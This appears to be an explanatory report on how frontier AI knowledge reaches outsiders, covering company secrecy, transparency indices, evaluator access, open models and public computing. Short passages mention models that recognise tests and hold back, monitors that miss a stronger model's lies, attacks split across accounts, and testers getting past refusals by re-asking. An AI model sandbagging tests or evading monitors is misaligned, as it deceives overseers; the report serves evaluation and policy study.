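# How Frontier AI Knowledge Reaches the Public and Policymakers from Outside the Companies

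## What AI companies know and how it reaches outsiders

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at a given time. Well-known families include OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write prose, produce software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job each. A model that was at the frontier eighteen months ago may not be there now. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the cut-off at a year behind the best performance on a broad set of tests. A model's developer is the company or other organization that trains it and decides on its release.

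To train a model, a developer passes huge amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple computing units. When the network makes an error, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. These strengths are numbers called weights, and a finished model is mostly a very large file of them. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, work through problems in steps and refuse some requests.

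The basic method for developing a leading AI system is in textbooks, but most organisations can't afford to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, spent on computing power, data and specialised staff. The computing power is concentrated in two countries. The United States has 75% of the computing capacity in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel adds that access to existing frontier models increasingly matters for building the next ones, which favours whoever is already ahead.

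Companies therefore build nearly all notable AI models. They produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey of the field. Universities produced one on their own and five jointly with companies. The research group Epoch AI selects notable models for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for heavy citation, so the figure doesn't cover every model. It is also an inexact measure of the frontier, because a model can qualify through citations without coming near the best systems. Companies' share of frontier models is probably higher still.

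### What a developer knows

Anyone can learn a good deal about what ChatGPT does by using it, but outsiders mostly don't know how it was made. A developer knows what went into the training data, what its staff filtered out, how much computing power the training took and which techniques worked. Developers released 80 of those 95 notable models without the training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (roughly, weights), the amount of data or the length of training for several of their largest models.

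The developer also has test results that it never published. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers of the published results can seldom tell the exact conditions under which the company ran a test, or whether it softened or left out a bad result.

Companies use new models for their own research and programming before anyone outside has access to them, and may keep some in house for good. Anthropic's staff used the company's Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development and reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from the Preview version, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two Claude Opus models, versions 4.6 and 4.7, also seem to have been used inside their companies first. *AI Behind Closed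 Doors* (2025), an early study of the practice, found it unclear whether such models go through the same tests as released ones. Developers still have no standard procedure for reporting on them.

After releasing a model, a developer keeps gathering information that outsiders lack, including logs of what people ask for, complaints from users and records of what went wrong. It also has the emails and board minutes in which its own people argued over whether a model was ready. Everything a developer holds beyond the model itself, from training data to staff accounts, is called non-public information. Economists would call this situation an information asymmetry, because the developer knows far more about its systems than those who must judge them. According to the UN panel, even government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share".

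Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Competitors would copy a training method, and a detailed account of how a safety filter works would mostly help people who want to get past it. Brundage and colleagues want far more outside scrutiny than exists today, but they accept that many details should stay confidential. They reject the idea that only the company should see those details.

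### How the knowledge gets out

AI companies decide whether their researchers can publish a paper and how much of the method it discloses. They have the same control over system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to describe its tests, abilities and risks. Brundage and colleagues compare system cards to a firm's financial statements, which the firm prepares and an independent accountant then checks. AI developers routinely produce system cards, but independent checks of them are still patchy.

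Selling a model also gives outsiders knowledge about it, because customers can test it. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 45 were available through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The developer sets the terms and limits the number of requests. It can also change the model without notice, which has made outside testers' results outdated in the middle of an evaluation. A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up this control, because anyone can download the weights and no one can recall them. It may still keep the training data and code secret. Only a fully open model comes with its weights, data and code, so that others can reproduce it.

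Some developers invite outsiders to examine their models or safety practices before release. An independent evaluator tests models and reports what they can do. An external auditor checks the company's safety practices and claims against a standard, which requires documents and interviews as well as access to the model. Both must negotiate with the developer over what they can disclose, and the developer has the stronger position because it can decline to take part. The contracts are usually confidential and written anew each time, and Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what anyone publishes about it. For audits, they propose that the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, should get the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

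Expert reviews are further removed from the companies. An evidence synthesis is a review of existing research, written to inform decisions rather than add new experiments. The reviewers decide what to write, but they depend on what others have already disclosed.

Governments get some knowledge that the public does not. California's law SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, though Charnock and colleagues observe that it does not specify what anyone should disclose about that use. The law and the officials who hold these summaries determine whether anyone else sees them. *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), by Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, describes a general trend of companies sharing more in private and new laws encouraging them to do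 so. Outside experts also advise officials, and the government that asks for the advice sets the terms, including whether the public may read it.

Employees can also disclose information themselves, whether by resigning and talking to a journalist or by going to a regulator while still in the job. They choose what to reveal, but risk breaching a confidentiality agreement. This is the only route that a company cannot fully control. Brundage and colleagues think that legal protection for whistleblowers would work largely by deterrence, because misleading statements are less likely where employees feel safe reporting them. However, outsiders often cannot check an employee's account without the documents behind it.

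### What each kind of access reveals

Outsiders may want to know whether a new model would help someone break into a company's computer network. How well they can answer depends on what the developer lets them see.

Black-box access lets a tester send a model inputs and read its outputs, but nothing more. The tester can build a practice network, give the model a hacker's tools and see whether it finds the flaw in an old mail server, writes code to exploit it and moves on to the next machine. If the model succeeds, the tester has largely established that it has the skill. Failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, its safety training may have made it refuse, a separate filter may have blocked the answer, or the tester may have asked badly. Testers can also miss a skill that the model shows only rarely. If the model would produce a particular working attack once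 in 10,000 tries, a tester who makes 1,000 independent tries has about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

A developer can make such tests more informative without giving access to the model's internals. It can switch off the filters, lend the tester a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse, or show the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts all of these as black-box access. Brundage and colleagues put the chain of thought in an intermediate "grey-box" class and helpful-only versions in another. So when an evaluator reports black-box access, it is worth checking whether that included any of these.

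White-box access also lets a tester inspect the model's internal numbers, which are its weights and its activations (the values that pass through the network while it works on a given input). The tester no longer has to find that rare attack by luck, because they can see how probable the model makes each successive piece of a given command. Some grey-box arrangements allow this too. The tester can also train the model a little further on examples of break-ins, to find out whether it has a hidden skill that anyone who obtained the weights could bring out. Activations may also contain signs that the model recognised the test and held back, though methods for detecting this are not yet reliable. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reviews these techniques one by one and concludes that rigorous audits need more than black-box access.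 A developer can give white-box access without handing over the weights file, by having the tester work through a restricted interface or on the developer's premises.

Even a tester with access to all of a model's weights would miss some of the risk of its use in cyberattacks. An intruder can break an attack into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. Academics demonstrated this first, and investigators later found criminals doing it. Testing the model alone would not reveal this, but the developer's usage logs might. Records of the training data would show the tester how much attack code the model had learned from, and so where to probe. The company's internal results would show whether a larger team with more time had got further, and whether the published scores came only from versions with the safeguards on. Such scores can make a model look safer than it will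 be once someone finds a way round the safeguards.

In practice, outsiders get only small pieces of this information. Charnock and colleagues recount that OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. Such a statement is useful, but outsiders still have to rely on the company's account.

The time evaluators have with a model matters as much as their access to it. The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. The evaluator Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues judge that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or re-run tests that failed. A five-day evaluation can therefore show that a model helps hackers,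 but it is weak evidence that a model does not.

### The institutions and the questions to ask of them

The institutions in the cases that follow differ widely in how close they are to the companies. University researchers often have to make do with open models and public computing because the centre of AI research has moved to private laboratories. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities struggle to reproduce or contest these laboratories' systems. Government testing institutes and non-profit evaluators sometimes see a model before the public does. External auditors examine the company that develops the model. Scientific panels and expert working groups run no tests of their own, but bring together others' findings for governments that have decisions to make.

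When judging an outside group that examines AI companies, it helps to know, among other things, what the group can see and who pays it. What it can see depends on the kind of access it has, the non-public information that comes with that access, and the time allowed. An auditor that lives on fees from the company it audits has an obvious reason to be lenient. An evaluator that charges nothing has a reason too, because it still needs the developer to invite it back.

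An institution with excellent access may be the one least free to publish what it learns, because a contract can give the developer a say over the final text and a government can withhold findings for security reasons. A report's effect also depends on who reads it. One that reaches only the developer's engineers may get a flaw fixed without informing legislators or voters.

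## What AI companies publish and what they hold back

For most of the 2010s the big technology companies published much of their AI research. In 2017 a group of researchers, most of them at Google, described the transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's language models. Anyone could read the paper and build on it, as OpenAI did. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* (2024), companies also recruited academics by offering higher pay and promising that they could keep publishing. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made companies less willing to publish. By early 2024 the leading ones were asking staff to keep advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

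OpenAI left the model's size, training data and methods out of its GPT-4 technical report in March 2023, citing competition and safety. Companies still give both reasons for withholding information. There is now a fair amount of evidence on what they withhold, though some of the best-known numbers are weaker evidence than they appear.

### Two disputes over what staff may publish

In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. They had spoken to seven current and former researchers. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" now had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer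 paper today.

A more serious allegation was that DeepMind had blocked some papers entirely, whereas an embargo only delays publication. One employee said the company had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals, particularly GPT-4. The same employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation.

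A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said that it routinely publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. The person also said that DeepMind was still publishing hundreds of papers a year, and that the new rules helped researchers, who had been frustrated by spending time on work that DeepMind would never approve. DeepMind itself said that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

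Outsiders can check part of this by counting published papers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) did so for five companies and six American universities. They found some evidence of a general decline between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep one at Google DeepMind. They mention the *Financial Times* report as a possible explanation, but also note that DeepMind had changed from a pure research laboratory into one that also develops a product, Gemini. DeepMind still publishes research. In January 2026 nine of its researchers released *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, which argues for measuring how uneven the abilities of frontier models are. Counting published papers cannot establish whether the company suppressed an unflattering one.

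The second dispute was about OpenAI's economists. In December 2025, Maxwell Zeff reported in *WIRED* that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, according to four people close to the matter. Tom Cunningham, one of the economists, had left in September. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's de facto advocacy arm.

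OpenAI disagreed. A spokesperson said the team studied disruption as well as benefits, and that the company had widened its scope since hiring a chief economist. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects. He added that because the company was putting AI into the world, people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes and build solutions too.

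Both accounts could be accurate. A company that feels obliged to offer solutions has a reason to hold back a paper on job losses until it has a solution to propose. Without seeing the unpublished drafts, outsiders can't tell whether the economists' work was weak, inconvenient or unfinished.

### How much companies disclose

The most systematic measure of company secrecy is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academics at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. (A "foundation model" is a general-purpose model, whether or not it is at the frontier.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators for their flagship models. A company gets a point, for example, for disclosing how much data it trained the model on or which outside groups tested the model for risks.

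Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores, which raised the average by almost ten points.

The average score fell 17 points, from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the same team, mentions that the criteria had changed but still treats the drop as a real decline. Much of the drop came from a change in which companies were scored. Several high scorers from 2024 were no longer in the index, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined it and averaged less than 22. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell about six points, from about 55 to about 49.

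Even those six points are hard to interpret, because the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. They wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from earlier ones, often making them stricter. In earlier editions, for example, a company could earn a point by describing its language model as capable of "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

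Better evidence of a retreat comes from facts that companies used to disclose and no longer do:

| Company | Disclosed in the 2024 index | Disclosed in the 2025 index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power | No supplier named |
| AI21 Labs | 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of training data | No figure |
| Meta | 16,000 chips of a named type | Type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number of chips |
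| Mistral | Weights of its flagship model | Weights kept private |

Meta also released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model of 2025. Companies became less willing to take part, with fourteen submitting reports in 2024 and seven in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its staff were too busy.

The companies that people worry about most disclosed very little in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for information about how they built their models. IBM earned all 34, and 95 points overall, so a company can disclose this much. However, IBM put the cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, a small fraction of what a frontier model costs. It has less to lose if someone copies its methods, and it sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying.

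Smaller AI companies receive less scrutiny than these. *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a preprint posted on bioRxiv in July 2026, states its conclusion in its title. A unicorn is a private startup worth at least a billion dollars. John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, had earlier led a similar study of health unicorns. MedCity News reported that the health unicorns had 425 papers in the medical database PubMed and that only 34 of these were highly cited, compared with 47 of 413 papers from former unicorns.

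A lack of papers doesn't by itself show that a company is hiding anything. Many AI unicorns do no basic research. They build products, such as tools for lawyers or call centres, on models they rent from others, and may have no scientific discoveries to report. The number of papers found also depends on the source searched. OpenAlex, a large public catalogue of research, contained no Anthropic papers when Strauss and colleagues searched it, so they collected the papers from the company's website.

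A small number of papers can also have a large influence. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, and attributed 64 papers to OpenAI and 62 to Anthropic from January 2020 to March 2025. OpenAI's papers had received an average of 278 citations each and Anthropic's 131, compared with 22 for the universities' papers.

### What companies choose to study

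Strauss and colleagues mainly studied the subjects of company research. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six universities, and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. Safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the universities.

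The companies concentrated on alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and on testing models, mostly before release. Research on bias, such as whether a model treats job applicants differently by race, came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words about the risks of AI in everyday use, including medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasion, false statements and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with any of these topics.

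The figure for the universities was only 6%, and two subjects account for almost all of the difference. The universities published about 53 papers on medical uses and about 53 on misinformation, whereas the companies published nine and eight. In proportion to their total output, the companies published about as often as the universities on the remaining subjects, but roughly twice as often on hallucinations and coding errors, perhaps because customers complain about these.

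A word search also misses papers on emotional dependence that use none of the listed terms, and it can't count studies that companies carried out but did not publish.

The whole field therefore seems to neglect real-world effects. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 71% of them academics. Most agreed that studies of how AI affects people are valuable. Such studies remain rare, although large experiments on emotional reliance and flattery by chatbots have recently become more common. The researchers said they lacked time, money and access to participants. Technical researchers also tended to value this kind of work less.

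Companies have fewer of these excuses because they already hold records of millions of conversations. They also have a reason not to look, or not to publish what they find, since a paper showing that a chatbot manipulates teenagers could be used as evidence in court. Strauss and colleagues propose giving vetted researchers access to privacy-protected logs and legally protecting those who share and study them.

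### Figures that only a company can collect

Outsiders can test how well a released model writes code, but not how much it speeds up research inside the company that made it. OpenAI published its own figures on this in *Research acceleration* in September 2026, and said it hoped such data would "establish a norm of public disclosure". The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every human workday. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software tools.

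The 3.1 figure measures how much work was put in, not how much of it was good. OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), reports that in October the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

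No university could have produced these numbers, and none can repeat the measurement. It would need the tasks from confidential projects, OpenAI's internal code, the models its staff used and the rule for deciding whether an agent had succeeded. A university could measure the same thing among its own researchers, but their work would be different.

This makes the rise from 23% to 46% difficult to interpret. Between March and October, researchers may have learned which tasks agents do well and handed over more of those. The success rate would then have gone up even if the agents had not improved. Or researchers may have given the agents harder tasks, in which case the figures understate the improvement. It helps to compare tasks that would take a person the same amount of time, but two three-hour tasks can differ a lot in difficulty.

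OpenAI has an interest in impressing investors with fast progress, though it also published the poor result on serving code. An outside auditor could check the figures without disclosing anything confidential by regrading the agents' work on a random sample of the tasks. If Anthropic and Google published figures using the same definitions, outsiders could at least compare the companies.

### What science loses

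Suppose a company announces that a new training method halves how often its model lies to users. To check the result by repeating the work, another laboratory needs the model from before the new training, the training examples, the test questions and the rule for what counts as a lie. If it has only the paper and black-box access to the finished model, it can measure how often the model lies now, but it can't tell whether the new method reduced that rate.

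The model may also have seen the test questions during training, in which case a good score may only reflect memorization. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Twelve published results on their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to reproduce them, and only IBM did so for its tests of risk.

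Leaving failures unpublished can also make a published success misleading. Scientists often accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If the method against lying does nothing and the company tests it in 20 independent experiments, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass this threshold. If one passes and the company publishes it without the 19 failures, it can mislead readers without saying anything false. Other laboratories may then spend months on a method that the company already knows is unreliable.

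Mistakes also last longer when nobody outside can examine the work. Theranos, a startup that claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood, had published no peer-reviewed research. Ioannidis pointed this out and called it "stealth research", but he could not show that the tests failed. According to MedCity News, his warning came months before *The Wall Street Journal* accused the company of massive fraud.

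Customers can try a chatbot and see for themselves when it gets things wrong. This offers some protection against false claims about the product, but very little against false claims about training data or about a model that the company uses only in house.

Secrecy also makes it harder to give credit. When a company holds a paper back for six months, another group may publish the same idea first and get the recognition. A company can also build on a university's work without anyone outside knowing. Scientists who have moved from universities to companies find it harder to move back if they have a gap in their publications. One former DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish is a career killer.

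The hardest loss to measure is the research that companies choose not to do. In some other sciences, companies and universities can divide the work. Neil Thompson, a researcher at MIT, told MIT Sloan that academic and industry research are roughly equal in size in pharmaceuticals. Universities look for new drug targets at a reasonable cost, and companies pay for the clinical trials. Thompson thinks AI is harder to divide up, because new functions for a system like ChatGPT have to build on the entire existing model. So if a company decides not to study how its product affects lonely users, a university can't easily do it instead. It can recruit volunteers and give them a chatbot, but it can't see what millions of people have already typed into one.

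### The reasons for secrecy

Companies most often cite competition as their reason for withholding information. Anthropic's entries in the transparency index give the same explanation for 27 of the 100 indicators, that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects the company's competitive advantages and intellectual property. The economic argument for this is reasonable, because a company would have less reason to pay for research into better training methods if its rivals could read about them right away.

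The argument is much weaker for other things that companies withhold. Ten of the 13 companies in the index disclosed none of the key information on the environmental impact of building their models, and it's hard to see how a rival would profit from knowing how much water a data centre used. Wan and colleagues also point to copyright concerns as a motive for secrecy about training data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright lawsuit, and companies that list their sources make further lawsuits easier to bring.

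Security is a better reason for withholding information in some cases. Google told the index's researchers that attackers who know where its training data comes from could plant harmful material there. It also argued that exact figures for computing power and model size, combined with other details, could help people reverse-engineer its approach. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld details of weaknesses they had found in widely used cryptography, after informing the US government. Publishing the details could have helped attackers before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems.

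But companies can often disclose something useful without helping attackers much. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, earned the point for describing how they protect their models' weights from theft. Wan and colleagues believe that disclosing this much does little or no harm to security.

Another reason for secrecy, particular to AI, is that a paper on cheaper or faster training helps every developer, including those that take fewer precautions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules. Anyone who shares his worry has reason to want some training methods kept secret, but also to want figures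 on the pace of progress made public, because governments can hardly regulate that pace without knowing what it is.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls on frontier laboratories to share safety research and agree on common safety principles. A company could publish its safety research and keep secret the methods that make models more capable, but the two overlap. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research, and it also turned a clumsy text generator into ChatGPT. A company that withheld everything of commercial value would also withhold some of the best safety work.

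The overlap doesn't justify every kind of secrecy. A comparison showing that a rival's model is safer doesn't reveal training methods, nor does a study of which jobs AI is replacing. If the employees who spoke to the *Financial Times* and *WIRED* were right, their companies were holding back such work, and neither security nor the fear of speeding up AI explains why.

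## University research on open models and public computing

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study it without asking the company that made it. A university laboratory can inspect the model's activations, retrain it, remove its safety training and publish its findings. But without the training data, nobody outside the company can trace the model's behavior back to the text it was trained on. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the institute's director, James Landay, calls the release of weights alone "open distribution" and says such a model is not open.

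Researchers need a fully open model to answer questions about training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release their best models that way, so universities and non-profits build their own.

### Models built in the open

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, makes a family of fully open models called Olmo. It released Olmo 3 in late 2025 in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The release included the training data, code, training logs and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training), according to *Olmo 3*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter by Nathan Lambert, who worked on the model. With these, a researcher can find roughly when the model learned a falsehood and look at the text it had just processed. In 2026 Ai2 added Olmo Hybrid, a new network design that used training data about twice as efficiently in some cases.

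Exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort, according to an internal estimate in Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). When Ai2 publishes that work, other groups can avoid the same dead ends.

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop the open model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, handles images and audio as well as text. It comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents, and a newsroom in Basel uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier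 models from private companies".

Stanford's Marin project publishes its training runs while they are in progress. Its 32-billion-parameter model was trained on Google's chips, and one person kept the run going on most days, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

### Experiments that need the training data

A language model may recognise a fact in one form but miss it in another that is logically equivalent. Yuan He, then at Oxford, and his co-authors studied this using Olmo and traced the difference to how often the names in a fact occur in the training data. Ai2 quotes him as saying that the work was possible only with a fully open model. Outsiders could observe the inconsistency in a closed model, but they could not count how often the names occur in its training data.

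Marin's Delphi experiment required control over the training as well as the data. The team wanted to know whether they could use small models to predict how well a large one would perform. They started with a fixed recipe that converts any computing budget into a model design, then trained a series of models at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations upwards.

The computing needed to train a model is roughly six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens it trains on. The same budget can therefore train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes a Delphi model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on only 7 billion tokens. In such experiments, researchers try several splits at each budget and note which gives the lowest loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. They then fit a curve through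 the lowest losses and extend it to bigger budgets. The curve usually has the form L = E + A/Cᵅ, where L is the loss, C is the computing budget and E is the loss that would remain however much computing one used. Researchers estimate A and α from the small models.

The Marin team registered a forecast of the final loss before training a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using 10²³ operations. The actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, which had taken 1/300 as much computing as the training run.

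Outsiders couldn't do this with a closed model because they can't train smaller versions of it on the same data. OpenAI described a similar forecast in its GPT-4 report but didn't disclose the data or the model's size, so other scientists couldn't repeat it. Anyone can rerun Delphi, or change one part of the data and see whether the curve changes.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that these models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the gap by testing open models and looking for earlier closed models that did about as well.

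One set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled software does. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. A full attack on one of these networks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

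The estimate covers only cyber skills. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. The closed models in the comparison all predate April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, so the seven-month figure may not apply to today's best closed models. An even larger open-weight model, Kimi K3, came out in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the American government's testing centre, found it significantly below the most recent frontier models.

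Universities' own models are further behind. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as the larger version of Apertus. Lambert judged in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, written when he left the institute in 2026, that fully open recipes for post-training were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and falling further back. Post-training is the later rounds of training that teach a model to follow instructions and reason.

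### The case against releasing weights

A company that finds criminals using its closed model can ban them, improve its filters or withdraw the model. Once a company has released a model's weights, it can do none of this for downloaded copies, and users can remove whatever safety training the model had. AISI's testers hardly needed to do so with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, because it refused hacking tasks only occasionally and they got past the refusals by asking again. A long run on one of the simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

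Stanford HAI replies that closed models are not inherently safer, since they can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. That is true, but it doesn't address the point that an open release can't be undone.

A better reply is that the fully open models add very little to the danger. Someone planning a cyberattack has no reason to choose a 32-billion-parameter Olmo when they can download Kimi K3. Researchers gain a lot from the weights, and AISI uses open weights in some of its own safety work. But this defence works only while university models stay weak, and many of their makers would like them to be stronger.

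Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. An October 2026 entry on AISI's *Blog* reports a test of this on open-weight protein models. The filtering was effective and selective, but its effect did not necessarily last if someone trained the model further to restore the lost ability.

### When findings carry over to frontier models

Delphi is good evidence that loss changes smoothly with scale as long as the recipe stays the same. Marin's 32-billion-parameter run is a reason for caution about assuming that training will also stay stable. The team reused the data mixture and training schedule from its own 8-billion-parameter model, and they mostly worked again. But around 70,000 to 80,000 steps into the run, the loss became unstable, even though the new model was only four times larger, and Marin records that the team had to change the setup to fix it.

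Findings are more likely to carry over when they concern something weak and strong models have in common. Frontier models also learn by predicting text, so the frequency of names probably makes some difference to them too. The effect could be much smaller, though, because a model trained on far more text has seen even rare names many times. Similarly, an attack that gets past an open model's safety training is at least worth trying on a closed one.

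An open model's failures are a much poorer guide to what frontier models can do. If Olmo can't tell a safety test from real use, a frontier model may still be able to. A monitoring method that catches every lie by a weak model may miss those of a model that lies better. Even a lag of a few months between open and frontier models matters, since the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete on their own doubles every few months, according to AISI.

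Researchers who find a cause in an open model can partly check whether it also operates in a closed one by predicting its effects and testing for them with black-box access. If the frequency of names matters, for example, a closed model should make more of these mistakes about obscure people than about famous ones. That result would support the explanation without proving it, because the company's secret post-training might produce the same pattern.

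Experts disagree about how much this limits universities. Chesterman and Loy think universities can't compete at the frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality of research and keeping it reproducible. Landay wants them to build leading-edge systems, partly because some behaviour appears only in large models. The instability in Marin's run gives his argument some support, but universities would need far more computing power to follow his advice.

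### Public computing power

American researchers can apply for computing time, data and models through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, started it as a pilot in January 2024 with help from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reported that NSF is making the programme permanent. In September NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it, which will pay for coordination, a web portal, training and user support.

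*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the NAIRR pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years. NSF counts more than 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners. California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for public computing, estimates NAIRR's capacity as equivalent to about 5,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips and considers this insufficient.

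NSF announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company, had promised to donate one million hours on H100 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, training the largest Delphi model would take about 70,000 of those hours, so the donation would cover 14 such runs. Divided equally among 900 teams, it would give each team one chip for about six and a half weeks. That is enough for many experiments on an existing model, but not for building a sizable new one. Some universities also have their own machines. Stanford trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 192 H100s in 2026, according to Marlowe's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2*.

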